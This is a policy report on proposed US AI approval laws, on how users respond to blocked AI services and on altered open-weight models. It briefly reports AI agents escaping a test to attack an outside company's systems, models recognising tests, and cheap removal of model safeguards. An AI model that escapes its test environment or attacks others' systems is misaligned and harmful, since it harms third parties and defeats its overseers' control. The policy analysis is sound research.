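By 1962, American drug law had moved the burden of proof from officials to drug companies. People who want the same change for AI can point to the number of worthless medicines that stayed on sale while the burden was on officials. Opponents can reply that scientists knew how to run controlled trials by 1962, and that nobody yet has an equally good test for AI.

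SAFE AI divides the burden of proof between the developer and the government. The developer has to meet federal standards, but it is up to the commerce secretary to find that a model is too dangerous. How much the developer must prove will depend on how officials write those standards. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer may have to satisfy the NSA for up to 60 days, but if the review is late, the developer no longer needs approval from the NSA or anyone else.

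The bills also differ on who has to go to court. Under the Senate negotiators' plan, a company could challenge the government's decision to block its model, but customers would probably have to do without the model during the case. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to sue first, so the model would stay available until a judge ruled. Developers would much prefer Anthropic's approach, but it could be too slow if a cyberattack were imminent.

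### The case for approval

Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never chose to use it. For example, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which was not taking part in the test.

In an invented example, a company expects to earn $300 million by releasing a model a few months early. There is a 1 percent chance that the early release will cause $50 billion in damage to other people, so the average cost to them is $500 million. Early release is bad for society, but the company will still want to do it if it doesn't have to pay for the damage. Liability law could make the company pay, but few companies have $50 billion. SAFE AI therefore makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and also lets the government step in before the harm occurs.

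An AI company that spends three more months on safety may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Schiff calls this a collective action problem in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. An approval rule that applies to every American developer would reduce that risk, because competitors would have to wait too. But it wouldn't delay foreign competitors that stay outside the American market.

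A shutdown law may be enough for a hosted model that misbehaves, but officials can't recall published weights, so they would have to act before the weights are released.

Requiring approval also changes a developer's incentive to investigate its own model. If the government must prove danger, it can use a worrying test result against the developer, who therefore has a reason not to look too closely. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by requiring tests and outside evaluators. Under an approval system, a developer can't release a model without providing evidence, so it has a reason to test. Carpenter and Ezell describe this effect in medicine.

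### Objections and replies

Large companies may end up controlling the approval system meant to regulate them. A $10 million review would take 1 percent of a $1 billion research budget, but it might take all of a start-up's money. The usual reply is to exempt small developers, as Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds do. These thresholds protect start-ups, but they also exempt any dangerous model that a small company manages to train cheaply.

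Exemptions do not reduce large companies' influence over the rules themselves. Anthropic has drafted a law that would apply to it and would let it pay its own evaluators. Government testers, as in SAFE AI, would be more independent at first. But inspectors who spend years inside one company may come to share its views. House investigators of the 737 MAX thought this had happened to the FAA with Boeing. Rotating evaluators between companies would probably help, although each would then know less about the models they test.

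A more familiar objection is delay, since a 60-day review could keep a useful model from hospitals and security teams. Letting developers release a model if the reviewer misses its deadline limits the delay but weakens the review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised a framework in which CAISI must evaluate models but cannot block them, and developers can release a model if CAISI misses the deadline. A review requirement with this exception is effective only if the agency has enough staff and tools to evaluate every release on time.

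An agency that could test two models at a time, for 30 days each, would finish about 24 reviews a year. If developers submitted 36 models and substantial modifications in a year, a third of them would be approved by default without a completed review. Developers could improve their chances of avoiding review by submitting at the same time as everyone else. Treating a missed deadline as a rejection would prevent this, but companies would then be unable to release models because the government hadn't hired enough people. Charging developers for reviews could fund more staff, though critics have accused the FDA of depending on the drug industry because of the fees it collects.

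Some supporters of approval welcome delay. Amodei wants development to slow down so that safety work can catch up, and he says Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

The government also lacks expertise. The people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that make them, which is one argument for independent verification organisations. Gottheimer argues that such organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. He is probably right about clearances, since a test of whether a model can attack military systems may use classified information. The NSA's advantage in judging whether a model will deceive its developers is less obvious.

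Even a skilled agency needs clearly defined terms to enforce rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a phrase like "critical safety incident" can take years to define. In 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and four years later officials still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. Supporters of approval can answer that the FDA acquired much of its expertise after Congress gave it new powers. But building that expertise took decades, and the FDA's example doesn't solve the problem of models recognising when they are being tested.

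The fear of political abuse became much more concrete in June, when the commerce secretary stopped one company's models by letter, without publishing a technical standard. Requiring approval could increase that risk, because it would give officials leverage over every new model. MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER would all place the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which sent the letter.

The reply is that officials already have this power, and a law could limit it. Published standards, written reasons and a right to go to court would make it harder for officials to punish a company for its politics. Those limits would have little effect if the department could still use export controls whenever it disliked the outcome. Anthropic's draft is meant to prevent this by making a court order the only way to suspend a model. A regulator outside the department, with members serving fixed terms,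 would also offer some protection. The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley called for an independent body.

Free speech is a particular problem in the United States, where courts distrust prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission to publish something. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state's film licensing system because it lacked safeguards. The Court required censors to go to court themselves, prove their case and get a quick decision. Nobody knows how far that reasoning extends to AI models. If judges did treat publishing weights as speech, Anthropic's draft would be easier to defend than MONITOR, because Anthropic's draft makes the government go to court and carry the burden of proof. A rule against letting agents attack other people's computers raises much less of a speech problem, since it concerns what a model does.

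Opponents also warn that requiring approval would help foreign developers, especially Chinese ones, overtake American companies. Amodei wants to slow down but takes this concern seriously, and he rejects a full pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. How far a company would fall behind depends on when it needs approval. If it needs approval only to sell a model, its researchers can keep using the model while they wait, so the company loses sales but little technical progress. SAFE AI's limits on internal use and on the growth of capabilities could slow progress more. An American law could require approval for foreign models sold in the United States, but people could still download foreign models with open weights.

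Others think approval is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is "too powerful for humans to control". A regulator that approves models one at a time may never find a good moment to stop, because each model is only slightly more capable than the last. A ban avoids that problem, but someone would still have to test each model to decide whether it was too powerful, so a ban would have most of the same difficulties.

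### The states, and the next Congress

Whether states can pass stricter laws may be easier to settle now than it was in the summer. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. The revised version would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, as would MONITOR and SAFE AI. Anthropic's draft, however, would override some state laws.

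Industry groups want a single set of national AI rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate measures the cost of having many state laws, so it can't show what a federal approval system would cost.

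Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because they wanted to keep the subject for their own committees.

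President Trump has repeatedly rejected calls for more AI regulation and could veto any of these bills. If every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says there are openings for legislation because both parties support some form of safety rules, but that the scope and timing of any law are uncertain. Maloy was the only Republican sponsor of the three bills that would create a new regulator.

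## What do users do when an AI service is blocked or forbidden?

Several of the bills in Congress would let the government block an AI model that people already use. Some users would then go without the model and lose its benefits. Others would switch to another model, which might be safer than the blocked one, just as dangerous, or more dangerous. Some would evade the block and keep using the model where officials can't see them. Recorded use of the blocked model would fall in all three cases, but the block would have worked only in the first two, where people actually stop using the model.

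### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority thought OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. It lifted the block about four weeks later, after OpenAI responded to its concerns. ChatGPT stayed available in other European countries throughout, so economists could use them for comparison.

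*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reports the first results from a study of programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. It was published while the block was still in force. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing new software fell by about half for two business days and then recovered. Programmers without a listed organisation showed no such drop. The fall was from a low base, since only about 2 percent of the affiliated programmers released anything on a typical day, and broader measures of their output didn't change significantly.

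A year later the two economists replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It covered more than 36,000 programmers and found no overall effect on output over four working days. But less experienced programmers were about 10 percent more likely to be active in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, or it may have distracted them.

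*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers throughout Italy's block of ChatGPT and for four weeks afterwards. Italian programmers' output fell by 6.4 percent compared with that of programmers in France and Portugal. The quarter of programmers with the newest accounts lost about 15 percent of their output and had not fully recovered four weeks after ChatGPT came back. More experienced programmers had no significant loss of output.

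| Study of the Italian block | Programmers | Time studied after the block began | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Two business days, then the next three | Releases down by about half for two days, only among those with a listed organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | Over 36,000 | Four working days | No overall effect; beginners about 10% more active at first |
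| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Eight weeks | Output down 6.4% during the block; beginners down about 15% |

The two larger studies have conflicting results for beginners. Programmers may cope without help for a few days and then struggle over a month. That can't fully explain the difference, because Bonabi and colleagues found a similar overall fall in output in the first week alone. The studies also define beginners differently and compare Italy with different countries. The longer study is better evidence of how losing an AI tool affects output, since most software takes more than four days to write. But it covers ChatGPT in spring 2023, and programmers now hand much more of their work to AI.

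Italian programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, though it charged a fee and ChatGPT had been free. Copilot fully supported only some programming languages, so if many people had switched to it, output should have fallen less in those languages. Output fell by 5.2 percent in projects that used only supported languages and by 8.5 percent in projects that used none of them. The gap is consistent with switching but well within the margin of error, and the researchers concluded that few people had switched.

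Evasion is harder to measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at Google searches for tools that get around internet blocks. On the first working day of the block, Italian interest in these tools was 52 points higher than expected on Google's index, which measures relative interest, not the number of searches. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. Use of one tool rose about 9 percent that week, while use of another hardly changed.

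Many Italians looked for a way around the block on ChatGPT, and some probably found one, though nobody knows how many. Employers may have limited evasion at work, because many organisations forbid circumvention tools on their devices.

Evasion also affects the estimates of what people lost. Bonabi and colleagues tested for it by looking only at the first week, when they assumed that few people had yet got around the block. But searches for circumvention tools peaked that week. If many Italians were still using ChatGPT, the loss from having no access at all would have been greater than 6.4 percent.

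### Researchers in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI doesn't allow people in China, Russia or Iran to use ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, looked for signs that scientists in those countries were using it anyway.

The researchers asked ChatGPT to polish abstracts, the short summaries at the top of scientific papers, that were written before ChatGPT existed. They then trained software to tell the polished versions from the originals. Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate", which helped the software identify the polished versions. The researchers then ran the software on preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal has reviewed them.

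By August 2023, the software detected ChatGPT in about 22 percent of preprints from China and 11 percent of those from countries where ChatGPT was allowed. Some of these detections were false alarms, since the software had also flagged 2 to 4.5 percent of preprints written before ChatGPT's release. The false alarm rates were similar in countries with and without access, so they can't explain a gap this large. Legal Chinese chatbots can't easily explain it either, because the first major one opened to the general public only at the end of that month.

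The two groups of countries did not differ significantly in the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the difference appeared later.

Scientists in China may want ChatGPT more because they often have to write in a foreign language. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still about 2 percentage points higher in the countries without access, but this gap is much smaller, and countries such as China and South Korea differ in many other ways. The study shows convincingly that the restrictions did not keep use low, but use might have been even higher without them.

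The method has other weaknesses. It detects a style of writing, which could come from another AI model or from a foreign editor who uses ChatGPT. It also misses scientists who use ChatGPT for programming or reading but write their own abstracts. If such scientists are more common in countries with access, the study understates use there. Scientists may also be better than most people at finding ways around a restriction. And because the software was trained to recognize the writing of an early version of ChatGPT, researchers couldn't use it unchanged to study newer models.

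### Resold accounts

A trade in access partly explains ChatGPT's use in restricted countries. Bao and colleagues report that soon after the launch, people were buying and selling approved accounts online, and small businesses were acting as go-betweens. They had no direct measure of the trade's size.

OpenAI required early users to connect from a permitted country and have a phone number there. In July 2024 it added further blocks because it was still detecting API requests from China. So the earlier checks had let some users through, although they may have deterred many others.

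Studies of digital piracy cited by Bao and colleagues suggest that restrictions may discourage casual users more than professionals. That might satisfy a company that wants to keep a commercial product out of a country. It is much less reassuring if the aim is to stop a few dangerous people, who are likely to be more determined than the average customer.

Resale also makes misuse harder to investigate. If ten people share a resold account, the developer's records connect all their requests to the original holder, who may know nothing about them. The developer can close the account, but the buyers may be able to get another.

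Checking where a customer lives is also easier than checking nationality. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) reported that Anthropic could not check the nationality of every Fable 5 user in real time. A French phone number, for example, doesn't show that its owner is French.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Italians who got around the 2023 block could still use ChatGPT because it was running in other countries. Anthropic turned Fable 5 off worldwide, however, so a resold account was useless. Users could wait for the model to return, go back to an older Anthropic model such as Opus 4.8, or try another company's. An article in the National Law Review advised businesses to look for software that relied on Fable 5 and consider disabling it or connecting it to an alternative.

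Four days into the suspension, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that it might help open models, including cheaper ones from China. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tested this by counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers choose among hundreds of models.

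| Week in June 2026 | Total traffic, in trillions of tokens | Anthropic | GLM | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 June | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 June (launch and suspension) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 June | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 June | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 4.5% |

The post concludes that GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. But the post's own daily figures suggest that the suspension is a weak explanation for GLM's rise. On Monday 15 June, the first working day after the order, GLM processed about 50 billion tokens, fewer than its usual 63 billion. Traffic jumped the next day, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 at a tenth of Fable 5's price. A cheap new model might have attracted these developers even if Fable 5 had still been available.

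The zeros in the table are also misleading. The older GLM-5.1 already handled 63 billion tokens a day in early June, almost 2 percent of the traffic, so the weekly shares seem to include only the new model.

The size of Anthropic's loss depends on the starting week. The post measures it from the week of the Fable 5 launch, when interest was unusually high. Compared with the week before, Anthropic's share had fallen by only 1.5 percentage points by the end of June, and its traffic had grown from about 4.6 trillion tokens to 5.6 trillion because developers were using OpenRouter more overall.

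These figures are consistent with many Fable 5 users returning to older Anthropic models, but they can't prove it because they combine all of each company's models. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service designed for switching between models. A company that has built its software around one developer's models would probably switch more slowly.

It is also unclear how much the suspension hurt Anthropic after Fable 5 returned in July. On 12 July the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was gaining users because of uncertainty about access to Fable. But the uncertainty he described was about whether Anthropic would keep the model in its subscription plans, and OpenAI had just temporarily relaxed one of its own usage limits.

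Ramp, which provides payment cards to businesses, has spending data from 70,000 companies. In July, 28 percent of these companies' spending on Anthropic models went to Opus 4.8, and no more than 8.3 percent went to Fable. Willison thinks this supports the idea that Fable's cost made it less popular. If he is right, many customers would have chosen the older model even without the suspension.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the order arrived. According to *Quantitative Analysis*, the research firm Forrester thought the direct damage was limited because businesses had not had time to integrate the model deeply into their work. Losing a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year could be much more disruptive, and might lead more of them to switch permanently.

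### Unapproved AI tools in hospitals

Employers restrict AI too, and some of their staff use unapproved tools anyway, a practice known as "shadow AI". Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information and software to hospitals, surveyed American health workers about it. *Survey finds use of unauthorized 'shadow AI' tools running rampant* (Paone, 2026) reports that the company surveyed 518 providers and administrators in December 2025.

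In the survey, 40 percent said they had encountered an unauthorised AI tool in their organisation. EMARKETER reports that 17 percent admitted using one themselves and about one in ten had used one for direct patient care.

The 40 percent figure does not show how many people use unapproved tools, since ten nurses may all have noticed the same doctor's chatbot. Descriptions of the figure also differ slightly, as HMP Global Learning Network calls it the share who knew of colleagues using such tools, rather than the share who had encountered one. The 17 percent figure is closer to a usage rate, but some people will have hidden their use, as athletes do in doping surveys. Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because hospitals worried about unapproved tools may buy approved ones.

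In a 2023 Salesforce survey, which Bao and colleagues cite, more than half of the people who used generative AI had used unapproved tools at work. That share is higher, but it covers only people who already used AI, so the two surveys don't show that the practice has declined.

In the hospital survey, "unauthorised" means that the employer had not approved the tool. The tool may still be legal, and a doctor could use the same chatbot at home. But a hospital that doesn't know about a tool can't check its answers or make sure it protects patients' data.

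In a survey reported by Library Learning Space (2026), staff said they used unapproved tools because the tools were faster or worked better. The survey also suggests that people may turn to unapproved tools when no approved one is available. Healthcare Innovation's *How Should Health System IT Leaders Respond to ‘Shadow AI’?*, based on an interview with Wolters Kluwer's technology chief, recommends regular audits and controlled environments where staff can try AI.

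Supplying an approved tool may well reduce unapproved use. Patients bought copied weight-loss drugs largely because they were cheaper, but a hospital can give its staff an approved AI tool for free. Doctors may still ignore it if it is slower than the chatbot on their phones. A one-time survey can't show whether supplying a tool works. A hospital group could test this by introducing one at a randomly chosen half of its sites and comparing how often staff use unapproved tools in each half.

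## Can approval reach open-weight and modified models?

Once a model's weights are public, nobody can switch it off for everyone the way Anthropic could switch off Fable 5. The copy in use may also lack the safeguards that persuaded an authority to approve the original, and when someone runs it at home, there is no supplier the authority could order to stop providing it.

Drug regulators face a small version of this problem. Carpenter and Ezell mention people who grow their own cannabis hoping to improve their health. A home grower can supply only a few friends, but someone who alters a model and posts it online can supply anyone with an internet connection.

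### How common are altered models?

Hugging Face, the main place to share open models, had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025 (Hugging Face, 2026). *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) reports that between January 2024 and March 2026 people posted at least 3,471 models there after deliberately removing the safeguards. They and others posted 8,164 compressed copies, which are easier to run on ordinary computers.

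Deleting an original model achieves little once other people have copied it. Others had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and those copies would survive if the producer's account disappeared. Producers are also releasing new originals faster, up from about 89 a month until November 2025, when the work became much easier, to about 338 a month afterwards.

Other counts differ because they define an altered model differently. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models altered in one particular way, up from about 600 in 2024. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) used a broader set of search terms and found 8,608 repositories (pages that hold a model's files) by September 2025, with 43.1 million recorded downloads.

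That study also tested 20 altered models and five unaltered ones on 50 unsafe requests, such as for help with crime or election disinformation. The unaltered models complied at least partly with 19.2 percent of the requests, and the altered ones with 80 percent. An approval based on the original model's refusals would therefore provide very little assurance about the altered copies.

These figures are a poor guide to how much harm altered models do. A model that doesn't refuse a question about hacking may still get the answer wrong. According to 10a Labs, 41 percent of the altered models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, which makes them small enough to run on a laptop and far less capable than frontier models. The 8,608 repositories were about 0.4 percent of everything on Hugging Face, and one popular unaltered model had nearly as many downloads as all of them together. One person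 may also download the same model many times.

10a Labs found 1,643 software projects that used or recommended altered models, and classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud. The other projects could serve good or bad purposes. A security tester, for instance, may want a model that doesn't refuse to discuss attacks.

### Who answers for a changed model?

A company that changes an approved medical device or aircraft is easy to find and can lose its approval. Many more people, often obscure ones, modify open-weight models. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 accounts that had produced altered models, and 61 percent of them had published only one.

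In the European Union, the duties fall on a model's "provider", usually the developer who puts it on the market. If a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the developer, not the host, is the provider, according to guidelines from the European Commission (2025). Someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

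The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, so a modifier would have to use more than 1.9 × 10^24 to become a provider. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the original computation.

Removing safeguards can take far less than that. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* cites a team that removed most of the protections from a model with 70 billion parameters for under $200. If $200 rents one chip for 100 hours, and the chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 1.4 × 10^20 operations.

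| Use of computation | Operations | Share of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 300% |
| EU threshold for someone who modifies it | 1.9 × 10^24 | 100% |
| Fine-tuning with 1 percent of the original computation | 5.8 × 10^22 | 3% |
| $200 of rented computing, on the assumptions above | 1.4 × 10^20 | Less than 0.01% |

A larger model would cost more to alter, but even $20,000 of computing would be less than 1 percent of the threshold. The rule covers a company that spends heavily to teach a model new skills, but not someone who cheaply removes its refusals.

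However, the threshold is only an indication. According to the law firm Freshfields, the test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Removing the safeguards from a model that is very good at hacking could plausibly count as a significant change in risk. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means. But the Commission has told developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers, so it would have some difficulty arguing that a particular modifier is one.

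A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original computation must use a fixed threshold instead, which is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. This can be much lower than the threshold for a modifier who knows the figure. Someone who didn't know how much computation went into Kimi K2.5 would become a provider at 3.3 × 10^22 operations, while someone who did could use nearly 60 times as much before becoming one.

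For most models, a modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the change. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the original provider may also keep duties of its own. A hobbyist might be exempt, because the Act covers models that people supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not they charge for them.

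Many original open-weight models also fall below the EU's main threshold. Developers of free, open-source models lose their exemptions from documentation duties if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b all fall below that threshold. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general ability, close to GPT-5's 150, with less than a tenth of GPT-5's estimated computation, though the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if it is as capable as the most advanced models.

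Under the American AI Security Act, the Commerce Department would write the rules for reviewing substantially modified models, in coordination with the Defense Department and the NSA, according to MeriTalk. If officials measured modifications by the computation used, they would miss changes that require little computation, as the EU does. A definition based on behaviour would cover those changes, but someone would have to test the altered model to know whether the definition applied.

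Neither definition would make people who modify models anonymously submit them for review. Bills that cover only models trained with at least 10^26 operations, such as the FRONTIER Act, would also have missed every Chinese model in October, by ChinaTalk's count.

### What would a delay buy?

Even if an authority controls every closed model perfectly, people may soon be able to download an equally capable open one. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), an independent check using another index, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

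In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in cyberattacks. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, and the seven-month figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The lag was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

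By October, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on a different set of cyber tests, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag differently, so this doesn't show that it had grown.

Suppose an authority holds back a closed model that is ready for release today. Assume also that the hold doesn't apply to open models, that nobody steals the closed model's weights, and that an open model with the same test results is equally dangerous. The hold doesn't slow open-model developers who work independently, but it does delay those who catch up by learning from the closed model's answers, because they can't start until the public gets access. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft bill aimed at improper copying of this kind.

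| Hold | Usual lag | Closed model released | Open equivalent, if its makers work independently | Open equivalent, if its makers need the closed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 months | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 5 |
| 30 days | 7 months | Month 1 | Month 7 | Month 8 |
| Six months | 4 months | Month 6 | Month 4 | Month 10 |
| Six months | 7 months | Month 6 | Month 7 | Month 13 |

A 30-day hold delays public access to the new ability by a month in every case. A six-month hold delays access by only four months if open-model rivals are four months behind and develop the ability independently. For the last two months of the hold, the public can get the ability only from an open model, whose safeguards anyone can remove, while the closed model with working safeguards stays off the market.

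The lag lets defenders use a closed model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an open one. If trusted security teams get the closed model immediately, as the June executive order allows, they have four months to prepare in the worst case. If the hold applies to them too, a 30-day hold leaves them three months and a six-month hold leaves them none.

Attackers can exploit some software weaknesses before users update. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

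The real situation is probably somewhere between the last two columns, and the lag could change. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models. If every closed model had to wait six months before release, the measured lag would also shrink, because researchers count it from the closed model's release.

### Where can an authority still act?

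The best time to intervene is before the developer publishes the weights, since that is the last time one company controls every copy. An authority should assume that users will remove the safeguards, and judge whether the model would be acceptable without them. For some models, removing the safeguards would make little difference. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's model did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in tests.

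Kimi K3 also shows how a developer can release a model in steps. Moonshot launched it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July. In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. An authority with the power to refuse approval could have used such results to decide whether to allow the release of the weights, although 11 days is a short time for a full review.

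After a model's weights are released, the repositories that host them can remove altered versions. Removing three accounts would have eliminated 52 percent of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, but it would have left nearly 4,000 copies from other accounts, as well as the originals. Anyone with a saved file could also post it again. One of the three accounts has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, and it would be useful to know whether its users went elsewhere.

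Removing altered models could still reduce casual use, though it probably wouldn't stop a determined criminal. 10a Labs found that software developers mostly choose altered models that are easy to install, and 43 percent of the projects it studied mentioned the same distribution service. The EU doesn't treat a host as the provider of a model that someone else uploads, so lawmakers would need to create a separate duty to make hosts check uploads.

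Cloud companies are more useful for enforcement against large models, which need many chips, than against small ones that run on a laptop. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* found only one altered model among the 529 on OpenRouter, which lets developers choose among models. However, 10a Labs describes a commercial service that commissioned an altered model and sells access to it. Such a company has customers and income, so an authority can identify and fine it.

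Congress is already considering a bill to help cloud companies report suspected Chinese attempts to use advanced chips through the cloud (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole*, 2026). A similar duty for altered models would be harder to carry out, because the cloud company would have to know which model a customer was running and whether it had been changed.

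App stores can refuse apps that rely on unapproved models. Under the EU guidelines, launching a mobile app can already count as putting the model inside it on the market. But users can avoid the stores by installing software on a computer. They can also talk to an altered model through an ordinary chat on the messaging service Telegram, which is mentioned by 110 of the projects that 10a Labs found.

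Governments can also control what they buy. The China FIREWALL Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. It would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on those models, according to MeriTalk. The bill was with a House committee in November.

The U.S. Congress has considered related measures, including the *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), which concerns one developer. A broader bill would have the government keep a public list of AI models from foreign adversaries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over ‘threat’* (2025). PYMNTS reports that agencies could not use a listed model without an exemption, and that a model could come off the list if credible evidence showed that no foreign adversary controlled or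 influenced it.

The China FIREWALL Act's ban on software could reach well beyond government offices. A company that sells the same program to agencies and private customers may drop Chinese models from it altogether, because keeping two versions is expensive. But a model's nationality is a poor substitute for a safety test. The bill would ban a Chinese model that passed every test, and it wouldn't affect an American model without safeguards.

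The last resort is to punish people who use a model to cause harm. Hacking and fraud are illegal whichever tool the offender uses, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the model was unapproved. But offenders are hard to find, because a model run on a private computer leaves no records with its developer. People who openly publish malicious software built on altered models would be easier to find.

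### The case for open release

The qualities that put open models beyond an authority's control also make them useful. A hospital can adapt one to its own work and run it on its own computers without sending patients' data to the developer. AISI points out that the developer can't change or withdraw the model once people depend on it. If a business had built its software on an open model in June, the software would have kept working when Fable 5 went offline.

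Open models can also be much cheaper. One long test run in AISI's study cost about $85 with the closed Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper models get less far on some tasks, and the lower cost also benefits attackers. Some safety research, including work by AISI's own staff, requires access to the weights.

Some supporters of open-weight models think openness makes the world safer. Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technological barriers, according to TechCentral. His argument is most convincing for defenders outside the small group that gets early access to closed models, such as a water company in a poor country, but less so when attackers can use a new ability before such a company can repair its systems.

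These benefits justify leaving most open models alone, because most are far from dangerous. They are a weaker reason to publish a model that could do great harm without safeguards, because an authority can later reverse a refusal but can't undo a release. Even then, refusing a model achieves little if an equally capable one is already available from another country.

### Can rules reach foreign models?

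Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in the summer of 2026 that a US standards body test frontier models before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but later they could offer a model in the American market only if it passed. The rules would apply to open and closed models from any country. TechCentral notes that Hassabis didn't explain how the body would make Chinese developers submit their models.

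A government has some power over a foreign developer that wants to do business in its market. The EU requires most foreign providers to appoint a representative there, which gives officials someone to contact, but providers of open-source models without systemic risk may be exempt. If a developer clearly states that its model is not for the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there takes on the provider's duties. This rule is sensible because it puts the duties on a business that European officials can reach, although it does nothing about people who download the model for themselves.

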